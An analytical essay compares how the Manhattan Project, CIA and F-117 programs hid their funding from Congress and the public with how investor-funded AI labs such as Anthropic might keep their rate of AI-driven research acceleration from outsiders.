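# How Funding Affects Secrecy: Government Secret Programs and Investor-Funded AI Labs

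## What is being concealed, from whom, and who pays

The people who run large technical projects cannot afford to pay for them alone, and whoever does pay usually wants to know something about what the money buys. Governments have sometimes kept this from taxpayers. The United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, and the F-117 stealth fighter decades later, while most of the taxpayers funding them did not know that either existed. Americans call an effort like the F-117 a black program, meaning that the government keeps its existence or cost out of the public budget.

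Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, cannot raise money through taxes as governments can. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, depend on investors, lenders and customers. Both also use AI to do a growing share of their own research, which could make AI progress much faster. Whether a lab could hide such a speed-up depends partly on whether its staff talk and its rivals spy. It also depends on funding, because a lab that needs billions of dollars from outsiders has to disclose some information to them.

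### Existence, capability and rate

A program can hide that it exists, what it can do, or how fast it is improving. Outsiders may know that a lab exists but nothing about its best model, or know a good deal about that model but not how soon the next one will come.

A lab's rate of progress is an unusual kind of secret because it is a comparison between dates. One leaked test score shows how good a model is on one date. An outsider needs scores from at least two dates to calculate the rate, and from at least three to notice that it has changed. A lab that published every model on the day it finished it could not hide its rate for long, because anyone could test the models and calculate it. To hide its rate, a lab therefore has to hide some capability too, at least for a while.

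AI labs routinely use new models themselves before releasing them, and a model at this stage is called an internal model. The AI Futures Project guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it.

Suppose a lab releases a model every four months, each four months of progress ahead of the last. On 1 January its research speed doubles because an internal model has taken over much of the work. The lab keeps to its old schedule and improves each release only as much as customers expect, so outsiders see no change. By the end of December the lab has made two years of progress, measured at the old pace, but its releases show only one year of it. More generally, a lab that speeds up by a factor *s* but keeps releasing at the old pace of improvement for *t* months builds a hidden lead of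 (*s* − 1) × *t* months of old-pace progress, in addition to any lag it already had between its internal and public models.

Something like the first half of this story happened at Anthropic in 2026, except that an outside group got to look. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying the lab's research speed. Its staff reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on staffing and training compute (the computing power used to make a model), and employee surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Even with unusual access, METR could not estimate the rate very precisely. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the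 benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other labs' models. Across that range, a lab that hid all of its speed-up for a year would have a hidden lead of anywhere from five weeks to nearly two years.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the public an estimate of that acceleration, but reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help other developers speed up.

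### The audiences

That explanation names one audience, other developers. There are at least five from whom a program might want to keep something:

- Foreign rivals, who could steal the work or speed up their own.
- Competitors at home. They can copy a method once they know that it works, and sometimes knowing that it works is most of the help they need.
- The public, whose alarm could turn into political pressure.
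- The legislature, which can ban or regulate a program, and which can also cut off the money if the money is public.
- The funder. In the public case this is the taxpayer, with the legislature deciding on the taxpayer's behalf. In the private case it is whoever buys the shares, makes the loan or pays for the product.

A program can be secret from one group and known to another, and officials don't always get to choose which. The AI Futures Project points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

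The same goes for a rate of progress. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version described AI's effect on the company's research as "not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Nobody lied, and the gap between the two versions is small, but only a reader of the public report would have come away fairly sure that the factor was below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic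 risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### Research acceleration

Research acceleration means a rise in the rate of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Speedups from buying more chips or hiring more people do not count. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain what they saw at Anthropic. Lorica reports their tentative view that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably mattering more in late 2025.

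Automation alone does not show that research is speeding up. Anthropic has reported that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. That share measures an input to research, and it could rise while progress stayed level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a field may need more and more automation just to keep up its present pace. It also notes that much of the evidence comes from lab researchers with an incentive to talk up AI's contribution, and that the labs hold the best data, such as internal productivity metrics and logs of code changes. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because they test what a model can do on set tasks and may not reflect how much real research it does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes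 that companies track other quantities, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital.

The main reason for outsiders to care is a possible feedback loop, in which better AI systems do more and better research, which produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include people from both OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates that once AI does all of the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if the historical returns to research effort held up and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Both conditions are highly uncertain, because the estimate rests on limited data and a shortage of computing power for experiments might stop the loop. But if something like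 it did happen, governments would have much less time to prepare for new cyber or biological threats, humans would be less involved in checking the systems, and whoever controlled the leading lab could gain a great deal of power. The paper also warns that substantial automation could occur without anyone outside seeing it, because labs use the relevant systems internally first.

### How public money reaches a program

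The United States government gets its money from taxes and borrowing. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (2020) explains that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and to borrow. The Constitution also forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that lets the government spend a set sum for a stated purpose.

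*The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes how Congress funds agencies each year. The President sends Congress a budget request, due by the first Monday in February. Each agency then submits a detailed justification covering its plans for the coming year and how it used the previous year's money. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each have 12 subcommittees, including one for defense. A subcommittee usually questions officials at hearings, drafts and amends a bill, and votes to send it to the full committee, which can amend it again before it goes to the whole chamber. The two chambers then settle their differences, and the President signs the final bill.

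An appropriation lets an agency sign contracts and take on other obligations that the Treasury will have to pay. The limits are strict on paper. An agency generally may not spend more or less than the amount appropriated, or use the money for another purpose or in another period. Inspectors general inside the agencies and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audit the spending afterwards.

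Secret programs can get money despite these checks partly because of what Congress votes on. An appropriations act consists mostly of short paragraphs, each funding one account with a lump sum, and an account can be as broad as "research and development" for a large agency. Congress may divide the sum further, but it doesn't have to. A member who votes for the account votes for everything inside it, named or not. When officials place a secret program's spending inside a larger account like this, that account is the program's host budget. Because the appropriations process runs through subcommittees, a handful of members can know what an item is for while the several hundred others vote on a total.

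### How a private lab gets its money

An AI lab gets its money mainly from selling shares, borrowing, deals with the companies that supply its computing power, and sales to customers. Anthropic is the easiest to describe because it began selling shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI was still private.

Before that, Anthropic sold shares only by private placement, to selected investors and without a public prospectus. In a private sale, a company can tell a few people a good deal in confidence. For a public sale, it must file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and anyone can read it, including competitors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its first public S-1 and still had $131 billion of it. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*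 (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the public offering then raised $81 billion, nearly all of it for the company itself.

Anthropic's cash plus the share sale comes to a little over $200 billion, far less than the company has promised to spend. Ortutay puts its commitments for computing power and infrastructure at $900 billion over the coming years, including $70 billion within 12 months, and its debt at $6.2 billion. The company looks comfortably funded for a year or two. After that, it will need much higher revenue or more money from investors and lenders.

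Some of Anthropic's computing suppliers also help finance it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* pieced together several of these deals from other companies' filings. Amazon invested $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and it also offers a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. A separate entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Because a lab's partners have to file, outsiders can learn how much computing power it is buying even if it files nothing itself, but they can infer little from this about how fast its research is going.

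### What the funder can refuse

Taxpayers cannot decline to pay for a program they have never heard of. A legislature consents on their behalf, and a few of its members can consent on behalf of the rest. Investors decide for themselves and can keep their money if they do not like what they hear. Most of their power lies in that ability to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. People who bought shares in the offering therefore had to be satisfied with what they were told before they paid, because they cannot later outvote the founders to demand more information.

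The claim to test is therefore that private funding works against secrecy, because a lab has to persuade its investors, whereas a government can spend its people's money without their knowing what it is for. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on how a lab might hide an acceleration, lists the need to keep raising capital among the reasons hiding it would be hard.

The same essay also gives a reason for doubt, which is that investors care a lot about user growth and revenue. A lab can show both without revealing its best model, let alone its research speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported that in mid-2026 Anthropic told investors its annualized revenue would pass $50 billion by the end of July, and it expected a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million. A lab could truthfully report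 figures like these whether or not its research speed had doubled.

Investors have heard something about AI doing AI research, though. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not build it. Investors can learn the company's goal from this, but not how much faster its research already runs. Those who are content with the plan and the revenue may never ask.

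## How the Manhattan Project's money was hidden from Congress

The United States government's first payment towards an atomic bomb was $6,000, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates to February 1940. In November 1939 the Uranium Committee, which President Franklin Roosevelt had set up to look into nuclear research, had recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard needed the materials to try to start a self-sustaining chain reaction at Columbia University. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the money came from the Army and the Navy, which could presumably find $6,000 without asking Congress.

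On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, told Roosevelt what British scientists had found about the prospects for a bomb. According to Atomic Archive, the President told him to find out whether the United States could build one and at what cost, but to come back before going into production. Roosevelt also indicated he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). That December the research office's uranium committee gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 to continue his work on separating uranium electromagnetically. The President and Bush could cover sums like this from funds they already controlled.

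They could not pay for factories that way. During 1942, Bush handed the construction work to the Army Corps of Engineers, and the costs grew quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By the end of 1942, Bush was telling Roosevelt he needed $400 million.

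Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, reprints the key passage of Bush's letter. Bush wrote that having to defend the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy." He advised Roosevelt to ask Congress in the spring for the $315 million still needed, as money that the President could spend at his own discretion. Roosevelt approved the full program on 28 December. (Atomic Archive puts the amount itemized in Bush's report at $500 million.)

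Besides leaks, Bush worried that any appropriations committee would see the bomb as science fiction rather than a worthwhile gamble, according to Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy. He may well have been right, since the project was a long shot and a committee that understood it could reasonably have refused. Secrecy therefore protected the project from Congress's judgment as well as from Germany.

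### Two Army accounts

Once the Army was in charge, the money came from two appropriations in the War Department's budget. One was for the Corps of Engineers. The other, called "Expediting Production," was meant to speed up the manufacture of munitions and was supervised by Under Secretary Robert Patterson. The best evidence for both sources is the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), which Patterson wrote to his superior, Henry Stimson, on 25 February.

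Neither label was exactly false, since the Corps was building the plants and the plants were going to produce a weapon. An official who charged a uranium factory to Expediting Production could argue that he had kept to the purpose of the appropriation, even though almost nobody who voted for it had such a factory in mind. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who covers Congress, describes the early transfers less generously in Statecraft's 2024 interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She says officials siphoned off money technically meant for other things, though she does not know exactly how they did it.

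According to Patterson's memorandum, War Department officials met the House subcommittee on military appropriations in secret session when they asked for new appropriations. They mentioned the project "in a general way" and explained that it was the reason the sums for the two accounts were so large. Patterson and General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, testified in closed sessions and off the record. The subcommittee's members therefore knew that a large secret project existed and roughly where its money was in the budget, but not what the project was for.

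### The briefings of 1944

By 1944 this arrangement was no longer enough. Edmondson told Statecraft that officials feared Germany might be ahead and decided they needed money from Congress specifically for the bomb. They wanted $800 million, more than a third of the project's eventual cost, and somebody in Congress would have to agree to it.

Stimson, Marshall and Bush met with House leaders in February 1944. Stimson and Bush met with a group of senators in June, without Marshall, who had another obligation. Edmondson's research suggests that the officials thought hard about the impression they made. Marshall's presence carried great weight with the House leaders, and Stimson wrote in his diary that he was disappointed the general could not come to the Senate meeting. The officials also put little in writing. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and told not to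 let even his staff know where he was going.

Accounts differ on how many legislators learned the secret. Edmondson says "seven or eight" in the Statecraft interview, and its introduction gives the number as eight. In *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024), a podcast episode about her article, she mentions a list of seven. Seven attended the two meetings. The House members were Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. The senators were majority leader Alben Barkley, minority leader Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, who both dealt with military appropriations. Three of the seven were Republicans, which would have made it awkward for either party to attack the other over the project later. The seven who agreed on behalf of Congress made up a little over one percent of its 531 members.

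It is less clear how much the seven understood. The Congressional Research Service writes that the War Department got essentially a "blank check" in February 1944 from leaders who "remained completely in the dark." It attributes this view to General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who managed the project, and to other experts. That cannot be true of all seven, because Thomas evidently learned what the weapon was supposed to do. He wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before the meeting, and that the idea of a single plane dropping a bomb vastly more powerful than TNT astonished him. Still, he and his colleagues could not judge whether the bomb would work. Rayburn later said that he had not heard of Bush before Bush came to brief him.

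The officials asked the seven to hide the money and to keep their colleagues from asking about it. The $800 million went into the military spending bill under "Expediting Production." The accompanying report on the hearings described the item in general terms as giving the armed forces modern equipment. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned it. The report on the hearings does record arguments about cadet training and the number of officers the air forces needed.

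Edmondson's account needs some care. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who says her original article made a number of errors and mostly reported what historians had long known. Her claim to have discovered something is the weakest part of her account, and the details she takes from Thomas's memoir and Stimson's diary are probably the most reliable. She also repeats a theory from another reporter, Tim Weiner, that the 1944 line item was the first black budget. Wellerstein's title gives that label to Bush's 1942 letter, which seems fairer, since Bush had already proposed paying for the project with money that no committee would examine.

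### Patterson's memorandum

A year after the House briefing, Patterson told Stimson in a memorandum that it had been "a constant problem" to get money from Congress while keeping the project secret. The project employed 120,000 people and was struggling to recruit more, so members of Congress were hearing about it from their constituents. Members had heard rumors of great waste and expensive housing. Patterson described "a growing restlessness and impatience" about the size and cost of a project about which members could get no official information.

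About two weeks earlier, the Expediting Production account had run short. Patterson and a General Richards went to the House Deficiencies Subcommittee, which handled requests for extra money during the year, and asked permission to move other War Department appropriations into the account. In closed session, they told the members the money was for the Manhattan District, the project's official name. They called it a project "of the most secret character" and said the department was working on it at the President's direction and that it was most important to winning the war.

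The members asked how much the department had spent so far. The officials told them $1.2 billion but declined to answer several other questions, which Patterson did not list. The subcommittee raised no objection to the transfer, in effect agreeing to give the project more money on the basis of its name, its cost and who wanted it.

This was too little for Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for military appropriations. Engel regularly looked for waste, and according to Thomas's memoir he paid his own way to military sites to do it. The project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stood out to him because the Army would not let him in. In early 1944 he had insisted on visiting the project, and Patterson had talked him out of it, "at least for the time being." Engel had since written to Stimson about it, and by then he knew less about the project than Soviet intelligence did.

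On 24 February 1945 Patterson and Groves went to see Engel in the office of John Taber, a Republican on the Deficiencies Subcommittee. Richard Wigglesworth, another member of the subcommittee, was also there. Patterson began by telling Engel it had been indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer. He then went over the project "in a general way" and told the congressmen that he did not know its nature himself.

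This is an odd statement from the man who supervised one of the two accounts that paid for the bomb. True or not, it meant the congressmen could not get the answer by pressing him. Patterson instead gave them a list of people to trust: Bush and other highly qualified men, who backed the project; the country's most capable industrial companies, which were building it; and Groves, who spent all his time on it.

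Engel replied that as a member of the Appropriations Committee he had a duty to find out what the War Department was doing with public money. He said he had "gone the limit" and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. This was a serious threat because Engel could damage the secrecy just by asking about the appropriation in the House, even though he would have needed a majority to defeat it. The House was due to debate the Deficiencies Subcommittee's report the following Wednesday, and Patterson told Stimson that they had to decide by Tuesday night how much to show Engel.

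Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson found most friendly, suggested that the department show Engel a rough breakdown of its spending on land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. Engel indicated that this might be enough, though he still very much wanted to see the Tennessee site. Patterson thought the breakdown would satisfy Engel "for the time being" and recommended showing it to him.

The breakdown was a clever offer because Engel could have used it to check for waste, such as whether the Army was overpaying for houses, without learning what the people in those houses were making.

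Patterson also wanted Stimson to discuss a visit with the congressional leaders he had already briefed and the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees. The congressional leaders would choose two senators and two congressmen for their "outstanding discretion and reliability," and these four would tour the two principal sites for "a general view." Officials could then have said that Congress had inspected the project, although people who already supported it would have chosen the inspectors.

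### Truman's inquiry and the visit to Oak Ridge

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, had asked about the project before Engel did. He chaired a committee that investigated waste in the war effort. The committee decided to visit the project's installation at Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building the Hanford plutonium plant. The War Department refused, and Stimson wrote to the committee about it. According to the National Constitution Center, Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his investigation.

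Truman learned something about the project's goal anyway. Wellerstein cites David McCullough's biography of Truman, which reports that Truman leaked it to a constituent. Rayburn later told a historian about another leak, in which he caught one of the seven briefed members talking to a reporter about the secret. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not. Bush had been right to worry about telling even a few members of Congress.

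In February 1945, Patterson was deciding whether Engel could see the cost of the roads. Truman had become Vice President in January, but he still had no full account of the project when Roosevelt died on 12 April and he became President. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, completed on 23 April, estimated that each bomb would have the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT.

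Engel did visit Oak Ridge that spring. Roosevelt had approved a trip for him and a handful of other congressmen, and Edmondson believes that Truman had to approve it again after Roosevelt's death. She found no record of what Engel thought of the site. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether it needed more money, but Edmondson warns against taking everything Groves said at face value. The congressmen saw the scale of the work before the first bomb was tested in New Mexico on 16 July. The public learned what the money had paid for when the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August.

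### The size of the host budget

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, though the exact figure depends mostly on the end date used. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. The Congressional Research Service gives $2.2 billion through 1946, about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million. The project could grow that much without a public explanation because it had no line of its own in the budget and, even at its largest, was a small part of government spending.

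To calculate how small, one needs the project's spending in a single year, and the two sources disagree about which year was the peak. Brookings says 1944. The Congressional Research Service says 1946, and puts peak-year spending at 1.0% of federal outlays and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP). Those percentages fit 1944 better, because together they imply that total outlays were about 40% of GDP. Outlays were a little above that in fiscal year 1944, but only about a quarter of GDP in 1946, after the war had ended. If 1944 was the peak, the project spent about $0.9 billion that year, which is 1.0% of federal outlays of about $91 billion.

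Patterson's memorandum allows a rough check. If the project had cost $1.2 billion by mid-February 1945 and $1.89 billion by the end of December, it spent about $0.7 billion in ten and a half months, or about $0.8 billion a year. That is close to the first estimate, though it could be off by a fair amount because Patterson's figure was a round number.

| Period | Project spending per year | Share of all federal spending | Share of War Department spending |
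|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 1944 | about $0.9 billion | 1.0% of $91 billion | 1.8% of $49 billion |
| February to December 1945 | about $0.8 billion | 0.9% of $93 billion | 1.6% of $50 billion |

The second row compares the project with government spending in the fiscal year 1945, which ended that June.

A legislator who looked only at the War Department's total would therefore have had to notice spending that made up less than two percent of an enormous wartime budget. Other military programs cost much more. In 1996 dollars, Brookings puts the project at $20 billion through August 1945, compared with $64 billion for tanks and $31.5 billion for bombs, mines and grenades. The whole war cost about $3.3 trillion, so the atomic bomb was roughly 0.6% of that.

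The same project could not have been hidden in a peacetime budget. The War Department spent about $0.9 billion in fiscal year 1940, and the bomb's peak annual spending would have doubled that total. It would also have been close to a tenth of all federal spending, which was about $9.5 billion.

The department's total somewhat overstates how much room officials had, however, because Congress had divided the $50 billion into accounts. Officials had to work within the two that could plausibly pay for the plants. When one of those ran short in February 1945, Patterson had to go to the Deficiencies Subcommittee and give its members the $1.2 billion figure. A large host budget makes a program hard to notice, but officials still have to explain the spending whenever an account runs out.

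A large budget could not hide the buildings either. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80% of the money went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4% to the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed them. Almost three quarters of the total was probably for construction and other one-off costs. Engel found the project because the Army had built something huge in Tennessee and would not let him see it, not because he had read the accounts closely.

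### Why legislators accepted so little

The spending stayed hidden mainly because of the war. The Congressional Research Service points out that members of Congress could be confident the public supported the war effort, even though the public knew nothing about the Manhattan Project. Voters were unlikely to punish a member for approving military spending without reading every item, but they might have punished one who exposed a secret weapon. Wartime censorship also made newspapers less likely to print what a congressman leaked to them.

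Secrecy also depended on trust in particular people, whom officials cited when they could not disclose facts. Marshall's word persuaded the House leaders, who then persuaded the other members. According to the National Constitution Center, the leaders told them that the spending was part of the war effort and beyond questioning. There was a reason for this trust. Rayburn said that a man who misled the House was ruined, because its committees would never respect him again, so Stimson and Marshall were risking reputations that they would need for every later request.

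According to Atomic Archive, Groves knew he would have money as long as the White House backed him. Patterson told the Deficiencies Subcommittee that the work was going ahead at the President's direction, so a member who refused the money would have been overruling the commander-in-chief during a war, on a subject the member knew nothing about.

The concealment depended on the war continuing and on the project eventually producing results that justified the money. James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt on 3 March 1945, within days of Patterson's memorandum, that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance yet of a working bomb. He wrote that the committees had cooperated in secret hearings and might continue to do so while the war lasted, but that the project would face relentless investigation if it failed.

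Byrnes was probably right. If the war had ended before the bomb was ready, the War Department could no longer have told Congress that the money was essential to winning it, and an account for expediting munitions production would have made little sense. The War Department budget that hid the project would also have shrunk. The department's spending fell to about $28 billion in fiscal year 1946, and a project costing $0.8 billion a year would have been almost 3% of that. Engel would still have been asking about Tennessee. If the bomb had not worked, officials would have had to account for two enormous plants and about $2 billion, with nothing to justify either.

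The counterargument is that officials hid the project's purpose much better than its existence. By February 1945 the members of at least two House subcommittees knew that there was a huge secret project, and one of the two subcommittees knew what it had cost. Yet after a year of rumors Engel was still asking about waste, and officials had kept all but a few members from learning what the plants were for. They might have kept that secret through another year of appropriations, particularly since Truman, who had led the other inquiry, was now president, but they could hardly have kept it through a peacetime investigation with the power to call witnesses.

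After the United States won the war, the bomb made clear what the money had been spent on. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission to take over the work. The government still kept much about its nuclear weapons secret, but the agency that made them was public, and members of Congress knew they were paying for it.

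## How Cold War black programs were funded, and the case of the F-117

During World War II, officials paid for the atomic bomb from accounts such as "Expediting Production" and relied on a few congressional leaders to head off questions. In 1949 Congress gave the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), created two years earlier, a permanent and more generous version of this arrangement.

The CIA Act (*Public Law 110*) allows other government agencies to transfer money to the CIA "without regard to any provisions of law limiting or prohibiting transfers between appropriations." A transfer needs the approval of the President's budget office but not of Congress, and the CIA can ignore any limits Congress placed on the money in its original account. Congress could appropriate money to the Army, for example, and the CIA could spend it on spies. In 1945, Under Secretary Patterson had needed a House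 subcommittee's agreement just to move money between accounts inside the War Department.

The act also weakened the audit. The CIA's director can account for spending on "objects of a confidential, extraordinary, or emergency nature" by signing a certificate, which counts as a sufficient voucher. Another section exempts the agency from any law requiring it to disclose its staff numbers, salaries or organization, which an outsider could have used to estimate its budget. The certificate power is still in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, although the director must now notify certain committees within 30 days of any "novel and significant" expenditure.

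Most of this spending was in the Pentagon's budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* (2007) describes intelligence programs as "largely contained, but not identified," within that budget.

### A taxpayer asks for the accounts

The clause of the Constitution that forbids spending without an appropriation also requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money. In 1967 a taxpayer named Richardson wrote to the government to ask for this statement, and the Treasury sent him its published accounts. He asked whether the CIA Act cast doubt on them and how he could learn more about the CIA's spending. The Treasury replied that it had nothing else to give him. Richardson sued, complaining that officials had asked him to accept "a fraudulent document."

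In *United States et al. v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled against Richardson by five votes to four. The majority held that he lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because he had not shown that the secrecy injured him in any particular way. He had only a "generalized grievance" shared with every other member of the public. The Court therefore did not decide whether secret spending was constitutional.

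The majority conceded that if Richardson could not bring this case, perhaps nobody could. They took this as support for leaving the matter to Congress and ultimately to elections, and added in a footnote that Congress can demand any accounts it considers appropriate.

But voters need information to use their votes. Richardson had argued that he could not judge his representatives without knowing what the CIA spent. The appeals court, which had sided with him, pointed out that he could hardly challenge an appropriation he knew nothing about. After the Supreme Court's ruling, taxpayers could not force disclosure of the accounts themselves and had to persuade Congress to do it without knowing what the accounts would show.

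### Special access programs

The military had its own system, the special access program. *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989), a guide written for Congress, explains that these programs limit access more tightly than ordinary secret or top secret work, and that rank alone is not enough to get in. By the late 1980s, congressional auditors had identified about 200 approvals for such programs in the Defense Department. A program could cover a single component, such as the guidance system of an otherwise unclassified aircraft, or a whole bomber. The government acknowledged many of these programs.

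Officials could hide a program's cost by listing the program in the budget under a meaningless name, as the Air Force did with a research program called BERNIE, and leaving out the amount. They could also pay for a secret feature from the budget of the weapon it belonged to, without giving the feature its own line.

The Pentagon still does much of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counts $89.9 billion in budget lines labeled as classified programs in the 2025 request, or 10.6% of the total. There may be more that the budget does not label. The same request put $45.1 billion in the Air Force Department's budget for other organizations to use, which makes the Air Force look much better funded than it is. Some members of Congress have tried to move this money into separate accounts, so far without success.

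In the 1980s, the House and Senate Armed Services Committees and the defense subcommittees of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees oversaw the military's secret programs. According to Maroni, the chairman and senior minority member of each panel could see everything. Other legislators generally could not, and the Pentagon ultimately decided who could. She found no committee staff member with access to all the programs, though the Pentagon maintained that Congress "collectively" knew about every one.

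### Lockheed's board

The F-117 was the first operational aircraft designed from the start to be hard to detect by radar, a quality known as stealth. Lockheed, which built it, nearly missed the chance because its earlier work was secret. In 1974 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, asked several companies for ideas for a stealthy aircraft, but not Lockheed. Lockheed's secret design shop, the Skunk Works, had already cut the radar reflections of its spy planes a hundredfold, but it had done so for the CIA and could not advertise it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992) recounts that Lockheed had to get a letter from the CIA before it could tell DARPA even a little about that work. It then joined the study on a one-dollar contract, according to *The Advent of Stealth*, a history by Pioneers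 of Stealth, an association of people who worked on these aircraft.

Lockheed's engineers wrote a computer program that predicted how radar would bounce off an aircraft made of flat panels. Pentagon officials thought this was just theory, so the company put a model on a stand and pointed a radar at it. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, remembered that a visiting officer saw nothing on the radar screen until a crow landed on the model.

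DARPA and the Air Force then wanted two flying demonstrators but would not pay the full cost. Together they offered $20 million, after an Air Force general had at first refused to contribute his service's share, and Rich needed another $10 million from Lockheed. Pioneers of Stealth gives a slightly higher total of about $35 million, also with industry paying a share. The request came at a bad time, because Lockheed had just lost billions of dollars on the L-1011, a passenger jet. The chairman and the president both "blanched" when Rich asked them for the money. But the president, Lawrence Kitchen, went with him to the board in 1976, and the directors agreed to pay after the two men presented the potential of stealth.

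This was the only point at which the project depended on private investment. Like anyone raising private money, Rich had to show people why they should take a risk, and these people had recently lost a great deal. But he had to show only a few of them, the directors, who could commit the shareholders' money without telling them what it was for, much as a few members of Congress could commit taxpayers' money.

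### One customer

According to the F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *Project Harvey*, Lockheed received the contract in early 1977 to build two demonstrators at 60% of full size, under the name Have Blue. One flew by the end of the year. Both eventually crashed, but the tests convinced the Air Force that stealth worked.

By then William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, had decided to move on to a fighter. Pioneers of Stealth quotes his instructions to start designing it, "make the program black, and run it out of the Pentagon." Five officers in one Pentagon office took charge. They paid for a six-month study at $1.9 million and then a one-year study at $11.1 million that began before Have Blue had flown. Lockheed got the contract to develop the F-117 on 16 November 1978.

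From then on, Lockheed had no reason to show the F-117 to banks, new investors or other buyers, because its only possible customer, the government, had already chosen the plane and was paying for the work in installments. With the L-1011, Lockheed had needed to spend its own money first and then convince airlines to buy the plane. The early F-117 studies carried even less financial risk for Lockheed, because the government reimbursed its costs and added a fixed fee. The Air Force team that monitored the program had six officers, which Lockheed's first program manager called "delightful."

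The government could also enforce secrecy by withholding payment. *Pentagon holds back 'stealth' progress cash* (The Press, 1986) reports that the Pentagon withheld payments from Lockheed after what one official called "a complete breakdown" of security at the company. A private investor, by contrast, might withhold money until a company disclosed more.

This arrangement could hurt shareholders of defense companies. Maroni reports that Representative John Dingell, whose House subcommittee investigated contractors, found that some companies working on special access programs had not filed all the required financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Some members of Congress suspected companies of using the secrecy rules to hide losses from their shareholders.

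The F-117 first flew on 18 June 1981, 31 months after the contract, and entered service on 26 October 1983. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) gives the final cost of 59 aircraft as $6.56 billion: nearly $2 billion for development, $4.27 billion for procurement and $295 million for construction. That is $111 million per aircraft. The Air Force preferred to quote $42.6 million, which excludes development, the base and substantial other costs. Lockheed's $10 million was small by comparison, though the program might not have started without it.

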